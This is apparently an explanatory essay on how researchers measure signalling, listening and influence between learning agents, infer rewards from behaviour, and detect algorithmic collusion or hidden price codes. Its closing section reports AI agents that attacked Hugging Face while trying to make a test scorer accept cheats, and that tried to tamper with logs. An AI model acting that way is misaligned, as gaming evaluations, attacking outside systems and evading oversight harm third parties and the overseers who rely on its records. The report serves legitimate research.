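Some language models in the pet game turned on the light for both animals, so the light did not distinguish one animal from the other, but an observer might still have thought that the models were communicating. An observer can also miss a real signal, because it can look like ordinary work.

Most papers on learned communication have simply tested whether agents earn more reward after researchers add a message channel. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept an increase as good evidence that agents use the channel somehow, but consider it a coarse measure. A higher score probably reflects better communication if the agents' only task is to send and interpret messages, but if they also move around and collect things, one training method may beat another because its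 agents learned better moves. Equal rewards with and without the channel don't rule out communication, since agents without one might do just as well by following a convention.

To test whether agents are communicating, Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second set of agents without the channel from the start, for comparison. Switching off the channel after training can mislead an observer because a neural network may perform badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. Blank messages can therefore lower the agents' reward even if the real ones contained nothing useful.

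### Measuring signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues test separately for positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Eccles and colleagues encouraged both behaviours with their auxiliary losses. Most agents that can communicate do both to a small degree, so researchers need to measure how much.

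Speaker consistency (SC) measures one form of signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and the same agent's next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Suppose the warehouse scout lights its lamp and then drives to a bay, and an observer counts what happens on 100 mornings:

| | Scout drives north | Scout drives south |
|---|---|---|
| Green lamp | 40 | 10 |
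| Blue lamp | 10 | 40 |

If the lamp and the drive were unrelated, each cell would hold about 25 mornings. The speaker consistency is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. It would be the same if the follower had been switched off throughout. Speaker consistency can also miss signalling, because it would be zero if the scout used its lamp only to report something unrelated to its next move, such as yesterday's weather.

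To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter takes one situation, keeps everything else the listener observes fixed, and replaces the message with each possible alternative in turn. If π(a | o, m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after observing o and receiving message m, then

CIC = Σ p(m) π(a | o, m) log [π(a | o, m) / π(a | o)]

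where π(a | o) is the listener's average policy over all the messages. The experimenter then averages the result over many situations.

An older measure, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, pooled across all situations. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used it to study learned messages. Lowe and colleagues show that it can miss real listening, using the example of a two-agent game whose payoffs change at random every round. One agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other chooses the best response. Because the best response depends on the payoffs, the same announcement leads to each action equally often, so the mutual information is zero.

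In a warehouse version, on some mornings the robots earn points for going to the same bay, and on equally many they earn points for going to different bays. Both know which kind of morning it is. The scout truthfully shows green if it is about to go north and blue if it is about to go south, each half the time:

| Situation | Follower goes north after green | Follower goes north after blue | Information about the follower's move |
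|---|---|---|---|
| Same bay pays | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Different bays pay | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| All mornings pooled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The CIC is 0.53 bits, the average of the first two rows. Instantaneous coordination uses only the pooled row, so it is zero, even though the follower relies on the lamp every morning.

### Messages that predicted actions and affected nobody

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play games with random payoffs. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and, respectively, four, six or ten messages. At the start of each round, both agents saw both players' payoffs. They each sent a message, one after the other, and then acted at the same time. Their interests partly overlapped, so they could sometimes both gain by coordinating.

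When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. With random payoffs, the messages became informative about the sender's next action. In the smallest games, speaker consistency averaged 0.20 nats, about the same as the 0.28 bits (0.19 nats) in the scout's lamp table. Speaker consistency was close to zero when the agents sent random messages. One agent's policy looked like a clear code for its next move.

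But the messages hardly affected the other agent. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and at least 97 per cent of the larger ones, the causal influence of communication (CIC) was within 2 per cent of the value it would have if changing the message had no effect.

To find out why the agents signalled at all, Lowe and colleagues changed how they trained them. The table shows the resulting speaker consistency:

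| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random message replaces each message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message policy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Agents' messages were just as strongly related to their own actions when the messages never arrived, so usefulness to the receiver cannot explain the relationship. It arose because each agent used the same network to choose actions and produce messages. To choose good actions, the network learned to represent games differently depending on the action it would take. The part that produced messages read from the same internal layer, so the messages also tended to differ with the intended action, even when that part had random, untrained weights. When agents used separate networks for the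 two tasks, most of the relationship disappeared.

The messages were therefore cues, even though the agents sent them over a channel built for communication. The receiver had little reason to use them, because the payoffs already revealed most of what the messages revealed about the sender's action. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these did almost as well without its message. Comparing rewards would have given the right answer here, since agents in the smallest games averaged 1.43 points with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

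Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but it could occur wherever agents use shared layers for messages and actions. The same pattern appeared when they gave agents a memory of the previous five rounds. A more basic check is to look at how strongly the receiver's network weights its message inputs, but this is useful only if the weights are zero. In these experiments, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, even though the messages had almost no effect.

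### Separating a message from its content

A message can also change how well an agent does without telling it anything relevant. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tests language models that send one another internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) instead of words. It compares a receiver's answers after the sender's real message, after no message, and after a message the sender produced for a different question, while keeping the receiver's own question and instructions the same.

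On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B, a small model, was only 1 percentage point less accurate with the real messages than with no message. Messages about other questions lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points, so having the right content raised accuracy by 5.17 points. Receiving a message of this kind at all did about as much harm as the content did good, which is why the comparison with no message showed little effect.

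On harder mathematics problems, the same model gained 15 points from real messages and 8.33 points from messages about other questions, so less than half of the gain from real messages depended on information about the question.

Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write itself a message with the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, this worked about as well as the sender's message, so a useful message doesn't prove that a second agent contributed anything. Each test used only 40 to 100 questions, and several of the effects in other tests could be zero.

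*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more specific check, which changes a fact that only the sender has, and with it the correct answer, while keeping the receiver's context fixed. If the receiver's answer changes to match the new fact, the fact must have passed between them. A message that merely distracts the receiver is unlikely to produce the right change.

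### Influence as a training reward

Jaques and colleagues used a similar calculation to train agents. Each influencing agent maximises a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and its influence on other agents' actions. To find the influence of agent k on agent j, the training program asks how j would have acted if k had done something else:

influence = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) log [p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

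Here aₖ is the action k took, sⱼ is what j observes of the environment, and the sum runs over j's possible actions. The probability p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is an average over all the actions k might have taken. If there are several other agents, the program adds up k's influence on each of them.

In a given situation, the long-run average influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, but the influence of single actions can differ greatly. Suppose the follower goes north with probability 0.9 after seeing the scout go north, and 0.1 after seeing it go south. If the scout goes each way equally often, either move has an influence of 0.53 bits. If the scout goes north nine times in ten, going north has an influence of only about 0.04 bits, because the follower would probably have gone north anyway, while going south has an influence of about 1.79 bits.

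Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in Cleanup, a game in which five agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. In one of the successful runs, a single agent had the influence reward. This influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about as they waited for apples. An agent that could not see the apples, such as one cleaning the river, could therefore tell from the influencer's movement whether any had grown.

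The influencer had turned its movements into a binary code. Unlike the messages in the random-payoff games, its movements were signals, because training had rewarded their effect on observers. The example comes from one run, so it doesn't show how often agents develop such codes. More generally, agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more apples in total than agents that could see one another's actions but had no such reward.

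*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward does not require influence to help anyone. Jaques and colleagues argue that this matters less when agents influence each other through messages. A listener that learns only from its own environmental reward can ignore a useless message, so a speaker should be able to influence it only by telling it something helpful. They found that agents whose actions depended more on messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in another apple-gathering game. But these correlations are across 100 different training set-ups, some of which may have produced agents that were better at everything.

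Other results suggest that the argument doesn't always hold, because neural networks do not always learn to ignore useless input. Rewarding influence produced no successful codes in Eccles and colleagues' digit task, and Zhang and Emu's receiver did worse after messages about the wrong question.

Jaques and colleagues also found that communication can be brief. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than a tenth of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high at those moments but hard to detect over whole episodes, so an observer who averages over an entire episode can miss it.

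### When the signal is an ordinary action

An experimenter can replace a message without changing anything else in the world, but replacing an ordinary action also changes its physical effects. If a scout drives north and a follower then goes south, the follower may have learned something from the scout's move, or the scout may just have blocked the northern aisle.

Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward with one agent trapped in a box that another could open. With an ordinary reward, the free agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it did so in 88 per cent of episodes, and its influence score jumped when the box opened. Opening the box greatly changed what the trapped agent could do, regardless of what it learned from watching. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines influence as one agent's effect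 on another's next state, which would include blocking or pushing the other agent.

The basic influence calculation suggests a way to separate the information an action carries from its physical effects. The influencer acts first, and the other agent's network receives that action as an input before choosing its own. The training program can therefore change this input without changing the other agent's memory or view of the environment. The separation is less clean if the influence takes effect a time step later, because the environment has already responded to the action. Jaques and colleagues' independently trained agents had to predict both how the environment would change and how other agents would react.

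For longer episodes, an experimenter could separate what the scout does from what the follower sees. Suppose the follower can see the scout only on a screen, and the experimenter can show it either a real or a false picture. Here are some invented results, showing how often the follower reaches the north bay:

| | Screen shows scout going north | Screen shows scout going south |
|---|---|---|
| Scout really goes north | 0.7 | 0.3 |
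| Scout really goes south | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Within each row, the physical effect is fixed, and seeing the scout go north raises the follower's chance of reaching the north bay by 40 percentage points. Within each column, the information is fixed, and the scout's presence in the northern aisle lowers that chance by 20 points. An experimenter who only made the scout go north instead of south would change both at once. Comparing 0.7 with 0.5 would give a difference of 20 points, half the true effect of the information.

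This test also has limits. A false picture may be unlike anything the follower saw in training, so an odd reaction might reflect confusion instead of listening. Sometimes the physical result of an action is also the message. In Witsenhausen's problem, for example, the fetcher learns the pallet's new position from a camera image. The experimenter can falsify the image without moving the pallet, but moving the pallet may also change the image.

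Correlations between ordinary movements are even less conclusive. Grupen and colleagues measured pursuers' influence on one another by adapting a measure called instantaneous coordination to their positions. Those positions can be correlated because one pursuer reads another's movements or because both react to the same evader.

### Coordination without shared meanings

Even when agents inform each other reliably, they may not use their signals in the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents in separate rooms. One sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the other, which then opens or closes a switch. They share a reward, but the sender can't see what the receiver did, and neither knows in advance which switch position goes with which light. Each agent plays both roles and keeps separate records of what worked in each.

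Suppose they earn a point if the switch is open when the light is red and closed when it is green. Ann and Bob could succeed every time with these habits:

| | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends, Bob acts | Ann sends X, Bob opens | Ann sends Y, Bob closes |
| Bob sends, Ann acts | Bob sends Y, Ann opens | Bob sends X, Ann closes |

Ann sends X when the light is red, but when she receives X, she closes the switch as if the light were green, so she would misread her own signal. Tests for signalling and listening would not detect this, because each signal depends on the light and determines what the other agent does.

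Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward, but only 49 per cent of the receivers' actions matched what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. In about 40 per cent of runs the agents nearly always agreed in this sense, and in another 40 per cent they almost never did.

The disagreement began to reduce rewards when a third agent joined. Ann uses X for red and Bob uses X for green, so a newcomer that treats signals from both alike cannot learn what X means. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was 0.80 out of a possible 1. Groups recovered if their original members agreed, but many of the others did not. The original agents' behavior may have been hard to change because they chose actions according to the total reward each action had earned, which already included thousands of successes.

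Groups that started with three agents who all interacted with one another almost always developed shared meanings. Ann has to understand both Bob and Carol, so Bob and Carol must send the same signals. Bob has to understand both Ann and Carol, so their signals must also match, and all three end up with one code. When two of the three could not interact, the misunderstandings returned. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same pattern in games with uneven rewards and with three states, but they did not test larger vocabularies or human partners.

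An observer can find mismatched codes from separate training runs through cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs. Two agents can also use mismatched codes with each other and still earn full reward. An observer can detect this without bringing in another agent by giving each agent its own signals and seeing how it responds.

### Groups of language models that send no messages

Other researchers look for patterns in a whole group instead of testing one sender and one receiver. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that each guessed a number, where the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or the others' guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses a lot, the total can swing too low,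 so it helps if they respond differently from one another.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two lamps show the same colour when the truck is north and different colours when it is south, and each lamp is green half the time. Either lamp alone provides no information about the truck, but together they provide one bit. If both lamps showed green for north and blue for south, their information would be redundant, since either would be enough.

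One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is mutual information, Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the sum of what the individual guesses predict. The test can miss synergy in a group with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it.

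Some patterns arise by chance or because each agent changes its guesses over time. Riedl therefore compared the results with shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, while others kept each agent's guesses in order but shifted them in time relative to the other agents' guesses.

The study ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents received only the rules, the rules and a persona, or the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. After correction for bias, the typical value of S was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence for individual groups was weaker. Only about 3.5 per cent of them passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance, although a test combining all the groups was highly significant.

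The instruction to think about others made the clearest difference. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given that instruction. Yet these groups were not significantly more successful than the others. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl suggests that group members need to share a goal but contribute different things.

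Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that anyone who says a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts should test for synergy in this way. But the amount of synergy found in the data depends on how redundancy is defined, and some of the requirements behind competing definitions contradict one another. They conclude that the choice of definition has to depend on the problem. Riedl's main findings held under two definitions.

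These tests can show that agents' behaviour is coordinated, but not that one agent has informed another. In the guessing game, agents could affect each other only through the shared feedback. If their guesses added up to 40 more than the target and one agent lowered its guess by 5, the feedback would still be "too high", so no other agent could respond to the change.

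## What can be inferred about a learning agent from its behaviour?

Most tests for communication need an experimenter who can replace messages or retrain the agents. An observer who can only watch has to make inferences from what an agent does. The usual way to infer an agent's goals is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a given policy or record of actions.

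Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and there are usually many. If the scout drives to the truck every morning, it may earn 1 point for this or 100, and it may earn half a point or nothing at the other bay. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, but it is only a heuristic.

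### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

More data can't always settle the matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even to an observer with unlimited data. One kind of agent they studied usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one. The probability of each action is proportional to

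exp(β × A)

where A is zero for the best action and negative for the others, depending on how much long-run reward they lose. The number β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. Suppose β is 2 and the scout loses 1 point by going to the wrong bay. It then goes to the right one about 88 per cent of the time. If it lost only half a point, it would be right about 73 per cent of the time. The scout's mistakes therefore help the observer, who can tell from their frequency how much they cost. But the observer has to know β. A scout with a β of 1 that loses 2 points by going wrong is also right 88 per cent of the time.

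Even an observer who knows β cannot fully identify the reward. Suppose the designers give each place in the warehouse a number Φ, and for every step the scout takes they add

γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

to its reward, where γ is the discount rate. This is potential shaping, and it leaves behaviour unchanged. Let Φ be 10 in one aisle and zero elsewhere, and let γ be 0.9. The scout gains 9 points when it enters the aisle and loses 10 when it leaves on the next step, which discounting reduces to 9. Staying in the aisle doesn't help either, because it costs 1 point per step. The extra rewards cancel out whatever the scout does, so no observer can tell whether entering the aisle earns it 9 points or nothing.

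Chance can also hide differences in agents' rewards. Suppose a conveyor carries the scout to the left or right exit with equal probability. A scout that earns 1 point at either exit will use the conveyor as often as one that earns 10 points at the left exit and loses 8 at the right, because both earn 1 point on average.

An observer who only wants to train another robot for the same job in the same warehouse can use any of these rewards, since they all lead to the same policy. The choice of reward matters when the environment changes. If engineers repair the conveyor so that it always goes right, one scout will keep using it and the other will avoid it. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the effects of an action change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome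 of an action as well as on the action itself.

Watching the scout before and after the repair would narrow down the possibilities, and Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Combining data would also help with agents that never make mistakes. Such an agent avoids most of the warehouse, which shows only that going to those parts isn't worthwhile.

### Agents that may be making mistakes

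Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that may remain however many environments the observer sees. People often fail to do what is best for them, and an observer may not know in what way they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy. Behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward, and with a suitable planner, any reward fits any policy. For example, each of these pairs explains why the scout drives to the truck:

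| How the scout chooses | What the scout earns |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for driving to the truck, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for driving to the truck, 0 for anything else |
| Drives to the truck whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any planner and reward that explain a policy contain enough information to reconstruct it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the policy. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases would probably be longer. For every realistic account, there is also one of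 about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

These results depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, so Armstrong and Mindermann call part of their argument semi-formal. They also accept that inverse reinforcement learning works well on many well-defined problems. But in those cases, researchers have assumed something about the planner that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. People who observe an artificial agent may have better grounds for such an assumption if they know which learning algorithm its designers used.

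### A detour that looks like a preference

Signalling adds to the ambiguity, because an agent may do things its task doesn't require in order to inform a partner. Suppose the scout is driving to the north bay and the follower is watching. The direct route runs down a central aisle that leads to both bays, so the follower can't tell which bay the scout is heading for until the last turn. The scout can instead turn early into a side aisle on the north side. This takes 1 point off their common reward, but the follower can then set off sooner, which adds 2 points.

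An observer who ignores the follower sees the scout take the side aisle and assumes that the scout chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(2 × value). If the scout gains nothing from being in the side aisle, the detour is worth 1 point less than the direct route, and the scout should take it about 12 per cent of the time. If the scout gains 2 points from being there, the detour is worth 1 point more than the direct route, and the scout should take it about 88 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely will now consider a liking for the side aisle about 7.4 times as likely as indifference. After ten such mornings, the ratio will be about 485 million to one, so the extra data will have made the observer more certain of the wrong explanation.

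A scout whose map is missing the central aisle would mislead the observer in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods that treat every mistake as random become inaccurate when an agent repeats its mistakes.

To distinguish signalling from a preference, the observer has to see what the scout does without an audience:

| Explanation | Detours with follower watching | Detours with follower absent |
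|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the side aisle, doesn't signal | 12% | 12% |
| Gains 2 points in the side aisle | 88% | 88% |
| Gains 2 points by informing the follower | 88% | 12% |

The last two explanations predict the same behaviour while the follower is watching. If the scout drives directly once after the follower has gone, signalling becomes 7.4 times as likely as a liking for the aisle. But this test can fail if the follower was always present while the scout learned to signal in training. The scout may then have no way to detect the follower's absence and would keep taking the detour in an empty warehouse, so the observer would mistake the signal for a preference.

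### Showing and doing

People often change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from it. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants moved across a grid. Half were paid only for how well they did the task. The others also had a reason to teach, because their pay depended partly on a partner who would learn by watching them.

The first experiment had three possible goals. People could reach one of them by going up and then right, or right and then up, but going right first also brought them closer to a different goal. For the two goals where routes differed in this way, people who were showing took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Those who were showing were also more likely to swerve on the way to the third goal. The researchers, whose model had not predicted this,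 suggest that people swerved to emphasise that they were now heading straight for it.

In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan squares. Each colour was either safe or lost people 2 points a step, and white squares were always safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. People who were showing made detours over safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white squares, and went back and forth between them. They returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Both groups earned about the same, since extra steps on safe squares didn't lose points. Like the senders in the Markov coding games, the people who were showing could signal by choosing among equally good routes.

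Ho and colleagues gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It still learned the true rewards better from showing than from doing. Unlike in the detour example, what people meant to signal matched what their routes implied when read literally. Someone who lingers on orange squares to show that they are safe also gives a naive observer good evidence that they are safe. The researchers had also ruled out positive rewards for any square except the exit, so the algorithm could not conclude that people enjoyed orange squares.

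Human observers also learned more from showing than from doing. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), other participants watched 464 recorded routes and judged which colours were safe. Showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling the observers that the person was trying to communicate had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.14, and this benefit did not differ significantly between showing and doing.

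### Which assumption is safer?

An observer that expects an agent to be showing it something can draw stronger conclusions from the agent's behaviour, but it may also draw them when the agent isn't trying to show anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this mistake with the opposite one, taking a deliberate demonstration for ordinary behaviour. In its example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and must work out from a person's walk whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking chooses grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is showing the robot what is allowed always walks on the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

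Suppose the robot thought both possibilities equally likely, and then sees the person use the pavement. If it expects ordinary walking, it still gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed. If it expects showing, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. Now suppose that crossing the grass gains 3 points when it is allowed and loses 1 when it is forbidden. A robot that gives a probability of 1/3 will cross, because it expects to gain a third of a point. These are the average results for each combination:

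| | Robot expects doing | Robot expects showing |
|---|---|---|
| Person is showing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Person is just doing | 1 | 0.75 |

The pair earns most when the robot correctly expects the person to show, and least when it expects showing but the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds, apart from ties, in every game with a common reward. Their proof compares neighbouring cases in the order. When the person shows, the robot that expects showing does at least as well as the robot that expects doing, because its policy is the best response to that person. When the robot expects doing, a person who shows does at least as well as one who just does the task, because the person who shows has adapted to that robot. When the person just does the task, no robot does better than the one that expects this.

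Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As expected from the proof, it was worse to expect showing from people who weren't trying to show than to miss it in people who were. But even with people who were trying to show, the robot that expected showing was slightly less accurate than the other robot, though the difference was not significant.

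Part of the reason is that people differ. The model of doing better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the model of showing better described only 70.0 per cent of those asked to show. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected showing fell to 90 per cent, while the other robot's hardly changed. The robot that expected showing would still have been more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

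A more accurate model of people did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan give an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better infers goals worse. One of the three people with goal 1 and two of the six people with goal 2 take an ambiguous path. Model A correctly predicts that people with either goal take this path a third of the time, so an observer who began with even odds can't tell from the path which goal a person has. Model B wrongly predicts that people with goal 2 take it two-thirds of the time, which leads the same observer to give goal 2 a probability of 2/3, the correct probability. Model B's error compensates for the observer's mistaken belief that the two goals are equally common. An observer who began with the right odds would have reached the same conclusion with model A.

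### Exploration and changing policies

Learning agents are also harder to interpret because they explore and their policies change. An exploratory move can look like a preference, and how often the agent explores may depend on a setting unrelated to its rewards.

In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the probability of each action was proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value. The temperature τ started at 0.1 and shrank by about 0.0005 per cent each round. If an agent knows from the start that one action is worth 0.1 more than another, it chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time at first, 88 per cent after about 139,000 rounds and more than 99 per cent after about 322,000. An observer who assumed τ was still 0.1 would conclude that the difference in value had grown from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.5, although only the amount of exploration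 had changed.

Inverse reinforcement learning also commonly assumes that the policy stays the same. *Showing versus Doing*, for example, calculates the probability of a route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps under a single policy. Suppose a robot goes north and south equally often for 50 mornings and then, having learned more, goes south on 45 of the next 50. An observer who pools all 100 mornings sees it go south 70 per cent of the time. With a β of 2, this suggests that the south bay is worth 0.42 points more than the north bay. The last 50 mornings alone suggest a difference of 1.10 points.

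The observer could discard the early mornings, but in a group of learners the later ones may not be stable either. Condorelli and Furlan point out that each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, so those rewards shift as the others learn. If the robot starts to avoid the south bay, its preferences may be unchanged, and another robot may have begun to block the entrance.

### High prices and hidden agreements

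Companies increasingly let algorithms set prices, so it is important to know whether behaviour that looks like collusion is collusion. Condorelli and Furlan describe economic research, including a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors, in which learning agents in simulated markets earned more than they would at an equilibrium of the ordinary competitive game. They add that people who used the same strategies would count as implicitly colluding. But quite different policies can produce the same high prices.

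Suppose two shops each set a high or low price every day. This table shows one shop's daily profit:

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 3 | 0 |
| Own price is low | 4 | 1 |

Two shops have the same payoffs as the players in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where charging the low price counts as defecting, yet an observer sees both shops charge the high price for months.

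One explanation is that each shop has learned to punish the other for cutting its price. A shop that lowers its price for a day gains 1 point, but if its rival then charges the low price for two days, the shop earns at most 1 point a day instead of 3. It would lose at least 4 points to gain 1, so it keeps its price high.

The other explanation is that the shops have not finished learning. Suppose each shop keeps only one profit estimate for each price, and after every sale moves the estimate for the price it charged halfway towards the profit it earned. At first both estimate 1 for the low price and 0 for the high price, so they usually charge the low price. One day both happen to try the high price and earn 3 each, which raises their estimates for it to 1.5. Both now prefer the high price, and their estimates for it climb towards 3. If they stop exploring at about this time, neither finds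 out that it could earn 4 by undercutting the other. Their prices stay high because neither has retested the low price, and neither shop would punish the other for a cut.

An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by forcing one shop to lower its price for a day. A rival that punishes price cuts will respond with a low price. The unfinished learner earns nothing that day, and its estimate for the high price falls from 3 to 1.5. That is still above its estimate of 1 for the low price, so it keeps its price high. But if it moved its estimate nine-tenths of the way toward the day's earnings instead of halfway, the estimate would fall to 0.3. The shop would lower its price the next day, and its ordinary learning would look like punishment, so the experimenter should stop both algorithms from learning before the test. Someone who has only a record of market prices can't do this,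 and may not be able to tell the two explanations apart.

Algorithms might also collude explicitly through their prices, much as bidders in US spectrum auctions seem to have used the last digits of their bids to identify licences. Condorelli and Furlan attribute that finding to a 2009 paper by Bajari and Yeo. Such a code costs very little, since changing the last three digits of a bid changes it by less than 1,000 dollars.

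An observer can easily find codes of this kind where there are none. Suppose a bid ends in 214, and the bidder is competing with a rival for licence 214. Random digits would match that licence one time in a thousand. Suppose also that the observer thought beforehand that one bid in a hundred carried a code, and that a coded bid would always name this licence. The observer should now be about 91 per cent sure that the bid is coded. But if the bidder and its rival were competing for 20 licences, and the observer would have counted any of their numbers as a match, random digits would match one time in fifty. The observer should then be only about 34 per cent sure. The case would be stronger if the rival stopped bidding for licence 214 soon afterwards, because a code is useful only if someone responds to it.

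### Written reasoning as evidence

Agents built on language models also leave written messages and reasoning, which can give more direct evidence of their motives. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents were trying to get the test's automated scorer to accept cheats, and the attack became part of their research into how to do so. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed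 if it had. Greenblatt adds that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and that METR thinks it could take weeks or months.
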